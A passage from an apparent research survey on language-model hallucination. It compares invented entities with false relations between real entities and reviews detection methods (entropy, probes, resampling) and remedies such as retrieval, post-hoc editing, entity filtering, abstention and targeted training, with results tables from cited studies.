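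The enrichment half does not hold when the question has a short list of possible answers. A model that knows nothing about a subject can still name a real country, as Llama 2 did for mantecadas and another model did for the made-up Tedoso Hall. Failed enrichment produces a real answer in these cases, whether the reason is linearity or the closed list. The table sorts examples by how familiar the subject is and by what the question asks for.

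| Subject | Country, city or sport | Personal name or title |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Mantecadas: Japan (real) | Chief executive of Dalete Systems: "Golan Vekstein" (invented) |
| Unfamiliar | Michael Batkin: pickleball (real) | |
| Familiar | Barack Obama's birthplace: Chicago (real) | Karpathy's paper: the ImageNet paper (real) |
| Familiar | | Yehudi Menuhin's father: "Salomon Menuhin" (invented) |

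In these examples, the type of answer predicts inventions better than the subject's familiarity does. All the answers in the middle column are real, while the last column has inventions for both an unfamiliar and a familiar subject. A few examples chosen by researchers can't show how often each combination occurs, but they rule out a strict one-to-one match between unfamiliar subjects and invented answers.

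The Menuhin case also shows that a familiar subject does not guarantee successful enrichment. A model may have stored that Yehudi Menuhin was a violinist without having stored his father's name. He could still be a known entity under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to get only two attributes right. The answer "Salomon Menuhin" could nevertheless be an enrichment failure under Yu and colleagues' test, because the right name, Moshe, might never rank highly. The proposal could therefore be consistent with this error, but only if enrichment refers to a particular fact and not to the subject as a whole. Nobody has reported the ranks of "Moshe" that would settle this case.

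A more basic problem is that the recall experiments mostly examine the model just before its first answer token, while an invented name usually takes several tokens. Part of an invented name can be real by itself, as the first name "Salomon" is. A model could also begin a real title and then complete it wrongly. Its answer would look like ordinary recall at the first token but end as an entity fabrication. The logit-lens test and attention blocking, as applied to the first token, would not detect this.

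Sparse features might eventually allow a more direct comparison. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features that correspond closely to particular types of hallucination, with functions it describes as fixed value anchoring, numerical shift and entity confusion. Judging by their names, these features concern mix-ups and altered values more than invented entities. A feature that is active during one type of error does not necessarily cause it. The paper presents interventions on such features as a promising direction for reducing hallucinations.

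A weaker version of the proposal could still be true, in which failed enrichment leads to invented answers more often than failed extraction does among questions that ask for a personal name or a title. To test this, researchers would need to let models finish their answers, check whether each named person or work exists, and apply Yu and colleagues' test to the same answers. They would need to make the comparison within a single type of answer, such as fathers' names. If invented names were equally common after both faults, the weaker version would also fail.

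## Detecting errors from a model's own signals

When a model fails to recall a fact, there may be signs of this that a detector can use without searching for evidence. Such a detector would help most with invented names, since a failed search is often weak evidence that something doesn't exist. Most research uses one of three signals: how uncertain the model is about its next token, how much its answers vary when it is asked again, or the output of a classifier applied to its internal vectors.

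### Entropy and probes

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability just before it writes a token. For token i, it is

H_i = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is 2.3. A detector can score a name of several tokens by the highest entropy among them.

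Token entropy treats different wordings as different answers. A model that hesitates between "Warsaw" and "the city of Warsaw" is sure of the fact but still has high entropy. Semantic entropy corrects for this by comparing meanings. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same prompt.
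2. Have GPT-4.1 compare the answers in pairs, and group two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

The entropy over meanings is 0 when ten answers share one meaning, 0.33 when they split nine to one between two meanings, and 2.3 when all ten differ. For a name in the middle of a long text, the method cuts the text just before the name and samples ten continuations.

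A probe reads the model's internal vectors instead. The simplest kind is linear:

p_i = σ(w·h_i + b)

Here h_i is the vector at token i in a chosen layer, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. p_i estimates the probability that the token belongs to an error. A linear probe adds almost no computation during generation, whereas semantic entropy needs ten extra samples for every name. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights, which can change the model's output.

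Training a probe on whole names has a complication. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to treat "born" as an error. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i a_i·BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens i in s)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label y, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers every token separately, with a weight a_i of 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 for all others. The second sum is the span-max loss, which uses only the highest score in each span s, so a wrong span needs just one high-scoring token, but every token in a correct span must score low. The mixing weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, which gradually shifts the loss from the first sum to the second.

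### What each failure should look like

These signals may work better for invented names than for false links. When a model makes up a name, many other names may be about as likely, so the name should change between samples, and the vectors at its tokens should show that the model did not recall it. A well-learned false link, such as Obama's birth in Chicago, should stay the same across samples. The names in it all appear often in training data, so there may be no single token that looks wrong.

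The hypothesis has exceptions in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so false relations can vary. Many of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues found reappeared in every rerun. The hypothesis can therefore be true only on average, and testing it requires separate detection scores for invented entities and false relations.

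### A probe for "hallucinated entities"

Obeso and colleagues ran the largest relevant experiment. They had several models write long, detailed answers about science, medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to check the names, dates, numbers and citations in those answers, and labelled each item as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

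To test this labelling, they planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked. It correctly labelled every span it picked out that contained a planted error, so it missed only the errors it had not picked out for checking. A person who checked 50 spans from real answers agreed with 84% of the labels.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

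| Method | Long answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy probably does worse on long answers because a sentence in the middle of a text can often continue truthfully in many ways. After "She corresponded with", ten samples could name ten different people she actually wrote to.

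Even the best probe makes many mistakes. With its threshold set to flag 10% of correct entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the wrong ones in long answers. If 20 of every 100 entities were wrong, it would flag about 14 of them, along with 8 correct ones. Label noise also limits how high any measured score can go.

The labels for these probes cover more than the invented things that the paper's title suggests. Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude that an entity must be both real and right in its context, so a real person in the wrong role counts as hallucinated. The "hallucinated entities" therefore include both invented names and substituted ones, and Obeso and colleagues don't report how many there are of each.

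They do report scores by entity type for Llama 3.1 8B. Dates were among the most common types, and the probes performed about as well on them as on people and the other common types. A wrong date is nearly always a relation fabrication, so many false relations must leave a trace that the probes can detect at the wrong word, contrary to the simplest form of the hypothesis. This doesn't show that invented people are equally easy to detect, since most of the wrong names may have belonged to real people.

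Obeso and colleagues say that their design doesn't cover errors that are "relational rather than atomic", which connect real entities falsely, so that no single entity is wrong. These are mainly predicate errors, a narrower category than relation fabrication. In "Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie in 1895", for example, the people are real and they married that year, so only "divorced" is wrong. Unless the labeller marks a longer phrase, that word lies outside every span and has the label 0, so the first part of the training loss trains the probe to give it a low score.

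In practice, the labeller sometimes marked longer phrases. The median span was five tokens, but a tenth of spans had at least 13. Obeso and colleagues found that long spans often contained relational errors, such as the claim that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The training data therefore included some errors that the design did not cover.

The mathematics scores also suggest that the probes detect more than false names. The probes had no training on mathematics, and a wrong solution usually contains no false name, yet the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.86. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned something about correctness in general. The score may also partly reflect length. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, so a long solution has more chances to score high. If wrong solutions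 tend to be longer, that alone would raise the AUC.

A probe attached to one model can find errors in text that another model wrote, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probes therefore can't rely only on the writing model's uncertainty, because the model reading the text never had to choose the name. They may partly detect that a name is unfamiliar, as the unknown-entity features in Gemma do. Asking the models whether a sentence of their own contained a hallucination gave an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, so the vectors contain information that is missing from the models' replies.

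More complex probes haven't changed these results much. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and trained it on the same annotations, using Qwen2.5 7B. The AUC on long answers rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of errors caught at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. (Their table lists the same value for each probe's accuracy and AUC, to four decimal places, so one column is probably a copying error.) *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes for hallucinated entities as a training signal to reduce hallucination.

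### False statements about real things

A purer test of false relations uses sentences in which everything named exists. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated such a test from Azaria and Mitchell (2023). The sentences follow templates, such as one that gives an element's atomic number, and the false ones contain a value that belongs to something else. A probe on Llama 2 7B correctly classified 83% of the sentences as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing.

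Random substitutions often produce absurd sentences that a model would never write, such as one about a zebra that flies. Servedio and colleagues therefore built a harder set. They kept only facts whose true version was among the model's 10% most probable candidates, as a sign that the model had learned them. They then chose false versions that were about as probable as the true one, or more probable, according to the model. Accuracy fell to 77%, ranging from 93% for cities to 63% for animals.

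The last test used Llama's own answers to trivia questions that it got right about half the time, and accuracy was only 59%. So a probe can often recognize a false link between real things when the model probably knows the truth and someone else wrote the sentence. It does much worse on the model's own errors, which are the ones a detector has to find. The drop doesn't show that false links are harder to detect than invented names, because Servedio and colleagues didn't separate the two in the trivia answers.

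Checking claims against the training data shows more clearly how the two failures can differ. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that flags a claim if its two entities never appear together in the model's training text. A newly invented name should appear nowhere in that text, so the check should catch it. But two real entities can appear together for many reasons, so the check can miss a false relation between them. On two sets of 200 wrong answers by OLMo 2 7B, it missed about 88 and 107. Between 59% and 68% of the misses were wrong relations between entities that did appear together. The check uses the training text rather than the model's internal signals, but a model's internal signals of familiarity come from the same text.

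### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether they depended strongly on the subject ("associated") or not ("unassociated"), and also tested how well detectors find each type. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUC.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B: associated | Unassociated | Mistral 7B: associated | Unassociated |
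|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector (probe) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject (probe) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's vector (probe) | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

(An appendix gives 0.89, not 0.81, for the probe on Mistral's subject vectors and unassociated errors.)

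Every signal worked well for unassociated errors and poorly for associated ones. The models' vectors may explain this. By layer 25 of Llama, the last-token vectors for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2, as did those for associated errors, because each vector had received information about its own subject. The average for unassociated errors was about 0.5, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to the prompts' shared wording. Unassociated errors therefore formed their own cluster, while associated errors overlapped almost completely with correct answers.

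Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. This finding partly follows from how they sorted the errors. Associated errors are those that depend strongly on the subject, so a detector based on weak dependence is bound to miss them.

These results do not compare false links with invented names. Each prompt asked for a real person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Prompts for a relative can produce an invented name in either group, but prompts for a date of birth almost never can. The table gives an example of each combination. Only the examples in the top row come from Cheang and colleagues, and the placement of the other two is a guess.

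| Wrong answer | Depends strongly on the subject | Depends weakly on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Names something real | Barack Obama's birthplace: Chicago | Brenda Johnston's birthplace: Portland |
| Names something invented | Yehudi Menuhin's father: "Salomon Menuhin" | Chief executive of Dalete Systems: "Golan Vekstein" |

Blocking attention to "Yehudi Menuhin" would probably change the first invented answer a great deal, because its surname comes from the subject. If so, an associated error can contain an invented name.

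The two divisions should still overlap. A strong association usually requires something in the training text to associate with, so most associated errors probably name something real. Unassociated errors can also name something real, as when a model guesses a birthday and gives a real date. The low scores in the table are therefore good evidence that some false relations are very hard to detect from the model's own signals. The high scores cover invented names and ordinary wrong guesses together, so they can't show that invented names are easier to detect than false relations in general.

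### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured stability directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question in a trivia set and a science set, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 15 others. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. The table shows the range of AUCs across four models and both question sets.

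| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Same-set probe plus a second model's vectors | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

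Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the entropy is close to zero when every sample agrees. Some correct answers vary a little between samples, so they can have higher entropy than the errors, which explains scores below 0.5. The probes' scores drop much less on these errors, so a self-consistent error can evidently leave a trace inside the model that sampling doesn't reveal.

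Adding a probe on a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Within the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, resampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

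Tan and colleagues didn't check whether the wrong answers named real entities. A model should give consistent answers when it has learned a false relation well, but it can also repeat an invented package name every time.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) classifies wrong answers by how the model responds when the question is asked again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings. The error is a semantic illusion if the model gets the question right in at least one other version. It is a confabulation if the model never gets it right and never expresses uncertainty. If the model never gets it right but expresses uncertainty at least once, the paper doesn't count the answer as a hallucination.

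With ten rephrasings, 62% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Most of the confabulations were therefore cases where the models would express uncertainty if allowed to.

The best signal differed by error type. Detectors that read uncertainty from a model's words were worst at finding confabulations, while those that used internal states found confabulations more often than semantic illusions. The types differed much less when averaged over seven uncertainty-based detectors, which missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions, though results varied widely between detectors. The detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained after the invitation to admit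 uncertainty.

A confabulation in this sense is an answer that is wrong every time, even if it changes between attempts. A model that invents a new dissertation title at each attempt and one that always says Obama was born in Chicago both meet this definition. Semantic entropy would be high in the first case and near zero in the second. The category therefore groups the invented title with the well-learned false link, although the hypothesis predicts that they behave very differently.

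Lucky guesses can cause errors to be misclassified as semantic illusions. If a model knows nothing and guesses randomly among the seven continents on each of ten rephrasings, it will be right at least once 79% of the time, which is enough for the error to count as a semantic illusion. The chance is about 3% for a birthday and practically zero for a dissertation title. The paper shows that the rephrasings don't reveal the answer, but that doesn't rule out luck. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rephrasings correctly, and Llama 13%. The test may therefore tend to classify wrong answers from short lists as semantic illusions and invented titles as confabulations, whatever the model knows.

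There is better evidence that models can state a false relation even when they can correctly answer questions about the facts that rule it out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists that require choosing between two candidates. Separate questions cover the fact that excludes the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. In 61% of the cases where one Claude configuration chose the wrong candidate, it had answered correctly about both facts. The original question names both candidates, so a wrong choice cannot be an invented name. Asking about the underlying facts separately could expose many such errors, while asking the original question again might not.

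### The comparison that is missing

A direct test would start like the one proposed for the two recall faults, with complete answers of a single kind from one open-weight model. It would then go roughly as follows:

1. Sort the wrong answers by whether they name something that exists.
2. Match the invented and real wrong answers for the subject's popularity and the number of tokens.
3. Calculate token entropy, semantic entropy and probe scores for both groups, and compare each group with the same correct answers.
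4. Train one probe on invented names and another on real but wrong ones, then test each on the other group.

If the hypothesis is right, semantic entropy should be higher for invented names than for false relations, and a probe trained on invented names should miss many false relations. If probes trained on each kind of error also detect the other well, the two failures probably share an internal signal. Software packages would be a useful extra test case because their registries are nearly complete and models often repeat the same invented package names.

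No published study appears to have made this comparison. The HaluCheck benchmark of Qiu and colleagues comes closest, but they asked models for a verdict in words and didn't measure entropy or train probes. Such verdicts also vary with the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for nearly all the English entries about invented things but for only 45% of the Chinese ones. Letting Qwen3 models reason first also made them less likely to say they were uncertain.

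The annotations that Obeso and colleagues published may be an easier place to start. They had Claude briefly explain each verdict, and those explanations might be enough to separate "no such person" errors from "wrong person" errors. Researchers could then score the existing probes on each group without generating new text, although predicate errors would still be underrepresented.

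## What reduces each kind of error

A detector can flag a doubtful claim, but a separate method is needed to correct it. Developers can give the model documents to work from, edit the finished text, restrict which names it may contain, stop the answer, or retrain the model. These remedies may not work equally well on both kinds of error. The correct version of a false relation between real entities has often been published somewhere, but an invented entity may have no real counterpart, in which case the only correction is to delete it.

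### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then take names from the documents instead of recalling or inventing them, but it still has to describe correctly how the named entities are related.

Legal research tools are a good test of retrieval because their vendors advertised it as a solution to invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three such tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The tests were run in spring 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the current products.

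Some of the improvement came from giving fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to 25%. Their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of hallucinated answer: incorrect answers, which contain a false statement, and misgrounded answers, which are correct but cite a source that doesn't support them. Its example of misgrounding is an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The legal claim is correct and the case is real, but the claimed link between them is false, so misgrounding is a relation fabrication.

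The hallucination rates combine incorrect and misgrounded answers. Separate rates would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers judged grounding only for correct answers. An answer that both misstates the law and misrepresents its source counts only as incorrect. Neither label shows whether a cited case exists.

The published examples suggest that false statements about real sources persist after retrieval. Magesh and colleagues explain ten of the Westlaw tool's errors in detail, and nine of them misstate something about real cases or statutes. In several, the court had held the opposite of what the tool reported. In another, the Nebraska Supreme Court supposedly reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which it has no power to do. The tenth error involved a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so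 nine to one is not an estimate of the true ratio.

Lexis+ AI shows the limits of retrieval. Its citations link to real legal documents, as its vendor promised, but it still hallucinated on about one question in six. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it attributed to him a real Virginia case that another judge had decided. *Hallucination-Free* argues that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and read the source to find them.

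Newer general-purpose models show the same pattern. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
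|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The difference between the first and last columns is large, although a dead link doesn't always mean an invented source, since the link check also fails for paywalls and timeouts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated, still well below the share of unsupported claims in Onweller and colleagues' results.

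The last column may be too pessimistic. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the method applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. A language model judged the support and gave no credit when uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes another evaluation, which found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The rate of support therefore depends a good deal on how strictly one defines support.

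More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic pages both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since a model that has read more pages has more chances to mix up their contents. Some of the decline could also come from longer reports with fewer citations per sentence, given how the method assigns citations.

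### Editing a finished text

An editing system can use documents to correct a text after the model has written it. FAVA, a system by Mishra and colleagues, retrieves Wikipedia passages about a finished text, marks each error with its type and rewrites the text. It replaces the wrong words in Entity and Relation errors but removes Invented errors, because there is usually nothing to replace them with.

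Mishra and colleagues compared FAVA's editing of biographies with that of other language models prompted to do the same job. They measured the results with FActScore, the share of a text's individual claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Editor | Text by ChatGPT | Text by Alpaca 13B | Text by Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
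| Llama 2 with retrieval | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA raised the score by 3.3 to 9.3 points, while the prompted models often lowered it. All of these models are now old, but the table shows that an editor can make the text worse.

We can't tell from the score which failure FAVA reduced. Suppose a biography contains ten claims and six are true, for a score of 60%. Correcting one false claim raises the score to 70%, and deleting it raises the score to 67%. A gain of a few points could therefore come from correcting birth dates, deleting invented entities, or both. Mishra and colleagues don't break down the gain by error type.

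In a retrieval experiment, FAVA raised the score of Alpaca 13B's biographies from 42.5 to 47.0 when it used the five passages that a general search ranked highest. Replacing one of those passages with the introduction to the Wikipedia article on the biography's subject raised the score to 50.1. An article about the right person gives an editor the evidence needed to correct false claims about that person, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a book or prize mentioned in the text exists. The extra 3.1 points therefore probably came mostly from correcting false relations, although some could have come from correcting inventions that the article contradicted.

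In a sample of 50 texts, human judges found 63.5% of FAVA's edits correct, compared with 17.2% for ChatGPT with retrieval. A wrong edit could replace an invented name with a real one that doesn't belong there, but the judges didn't record how often this happened.

### Allowing only known names

A more direct remedy is to allow only names on an approved list, which in summarization is the set of names in the article. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan et al., 2021) applied an early version of this rule to the training data. It removed reference summaries, or sentences from them, that mentioned entities missing from the article, so that the summarizer would not learn to add such names.

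The counts that Cao and colleagues made for BART's XSum summaries show what a perfect filter of this kind could achieve. The result depends on what the system does with the gap (bad additions are new names that were false or unconfirmed):

| | Misplaced names from the article | Bad additions | Correct additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55 | 421 | 441 |
| Filter deletes every new name | 55 | 0 | 0 |
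| Filter replaces every new name with a wrong name from the article | 917 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion would reduce the errors from 476 to 55, but it would also remove 441 correct details. The last row shows the worst case, where the number of errors nearly doubles from 476 and every error is a false relation. A real system would fall in between, since some replacements would be right. The filter does not catch the 55 misplaced names, because they are all on the list.

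For text without a source document, the list has to be a register of software packages or court decisions, which a system can consult before it shows the answer. This has the same limits as checking finished text, since a real case still passes even if it held the opposite of what the answer claims.

A filter can also hide evidence of an error. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool writes its statements before adding citations, then suppresses any citation that Westlaw's database marks as no longer good law. If so, the filter leaves the doubtful claim in place and makes it harder to check by removing the case's name.

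### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid an error by declining to answer. Obeso and colleagues used one of their probes to score each token as a model wrote its answer. If any score rose above a threshold, the system stopped and replied "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, which is at most 24 right answers and at least 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. Lowering the probe's threshold made the remaining answers more reliable but also blocked many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues estimate that a meaningful reduction in hallucinations would also block about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff they consider impractical for real use.

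Withholding an answer can't turn an invented name into a false link, because the system puts nothing in its place, but it could change the mix of errors that reach the reader. In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, probes were much worse at detecting errors when the wrong answer was strongly associated with the subject, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace. If the same is true on SimpleQA, these well-learned false links will make up a larger share of the errors that still reach the reader. Obeso and colleagues count only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so their results can't confirm this.

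### Training against the two recall faults

Yu and colleagues designed a training method around the two recall faults, failed enrichment and failed extraction. It takes questions that a model answered wrongly and adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

L = −Σ log p_m(y) − Σ log [p_a(y) / p_a(y′)]

Here y is the first token of the right answer, and y′ is the model's wrong answer. p_m and p_a are the probabilities that the logit lens gives from the outputs of an MLP layer and an attention layer. Each sum covers a chosen range of layers. The first sum rewards the MLPs for retrieving the right answer, which addresses enrichment. The second rewards the attention heads for favouring the right answer over the wrong one, which addresses extraction.

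They tested the method on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The "repaired" columns give accuracy on reworded versions of the questions that the model had originally got wrong. The "kept" columns give accuracy on questions that it had originally got right. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Repaired: Natural Questions | Repaired: TruthfulQA | Kept: Natural Questions | Kept: TruthfulQA |
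|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 48.2% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 44.1% | 82.3% | 96.5% |
| MEND | 39.8% | 33.7% | 86.9% | 40.5% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 27.5% | 36.8% | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| DoLa | 27.0% | 43.4% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

MEND trains a second network to edit the model's weights to encode a particular fact. DoLa leaves the weights unchanged and chooses each token by comparing the predictions of late and early layers. Across the three models tested, DoLa corrected 38% to 47% of the errors on TruthfulQA but only 17% to 27% of those on Natural Questions. MEND did fairly well on Natural Questions but worse on TruthfulQA, where it also damaged many correct answers.

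Yu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the two faults. They argue that models fail on Natural Questions mainly because they lack knowledge about the subject, which DoLa can't supply. On TruthfulQA, in their view, models fail because they can't distinguish the true answer from tempting alternatives, and adding facts with MEND does little to fix that.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Yu and colleagues didn't sort the errors in either benchmark into enrichment and extraction failures. The scoring also differed, since the models had to write out an answer on Natural Questions but only had to give the true option a higher probability than the false ones on TruthfulQA. MEND, fine-tuning and the new method all had access to the right answers during training, whereas DoLa did not. That alone could explain why DoLa did poorly on questions that ask for a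 specific fact.

The repaired questions were also rewordings of the training questions. The results therefore show that the method teaches a model particular answers with little damage to others, but not that the model invents less about subjects outside the training set. The model could not invent answers on TruthfulQA, where the options were fixed, and the scoring on Natural Questions did not distinguish invented names from real but wrong ones.

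### Rewarding corrections and retractions

*Features as Rewards* describes a method that aims at a general habit instead of particular facts. It trains Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to deal with its own doubtful claims:

1. One probe finds the checkable items in the model's text, and another estimates whether each is wrong.
2. When the second probe flags an item, the system asks the model to maintain, correct or retract it.
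3. Two further probes score the corrections and retractions, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as the reward.

As the trained model writes, the system can insert its correction or retraction into the text, and the model continues from there. With this set-up, the rate of hallucination was 58% lower than with the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with, and 13 from corrections and retractions that resolved errors. The other 35 came from their effect on the rest of the text, since the model seems to write more carefully after a retraction. The average number of checkable items per answer also fell, from 63.6 to 59.1, so a small part of the gain may come from saying less.

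The most relevant figures for invented names come from the original model, before the training. It responded to 1.14 million items that a fact-checking model had marked as unsupported, trying to correct 48% of them, maintaining 39% and retracting 13%. Only 14.7% of the graded corrections fixed the error, while 72.9% failed to address it and 3.1% fixed it but introduced a new one. The model was much better at withdrawing false claims than at correcting them, with 69.4% of retractions withdrawing the right claim.

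After training, the probes detected 56% of the model's remaining hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

Whether a model should correct a claim or retract it can depend on the kind of error. If a model names Salomon Menuhin as Yehudi Menuhin's father, the correct name can replace the wrong one. If it claims that a novel inspired a non-existent musical, a retraction may be the only truthful response. The training favours corrections by targeting 60 for every 40 retractions and giving retractions a lower maximum reward. This could encourage a model to supply another name when it should withdraw the claim, although a false correction should earn a low reward.

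The results don't show whether this happened. The fact-checking model gave each item a single verdict, counting it as supported only if it was both real and correct in its context. The 58% reduction therefore covers invented names, misused real names and other unsupported details together. Recording which condition each item failed would have separated the two failures.

### Do real names replace invented ones?

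A remedy for invented names might lead the system to use real but wrong names instead, creating false relations between real things. This is a concern only if the number of false relations rises. Their share of the remaining errors always rises when inventions are removed, even if their number stays the same, and that is harmless in itself.

The arithmetic is simple for a system that looks up each answer and tries again whenever the name doesn't exist. Let i be the probability that an answer is invented, w that it is real but wrong, and c that it is right. If every attempt has the same probabilities, the final answer is a false relation with probability

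w / (w + c)

If 20% of answers name an invented entity (i), 30% state a false relation (w) and 50% are correct (c), retrying after a failed lookup reduces the total error rate from 50% to 37.5% but raises the rate of false relations from 30% to 37.5%. If only 1% of answers are correct, with i = 70% and w = 29%, retrying raises the rate of false relations from 29% to about 97%. Leaving the answer blank after a failed lookup would keep it at 29%.

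Retrying is arguably an improvement because it never increases the total number of errors, but it also removes a warning. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the search for *Varghese* found no such case, which was good evidence that the rest of the argument was flawed too. A system that retried until it found a real case would have made the same weak argument with a citation that passes the check.

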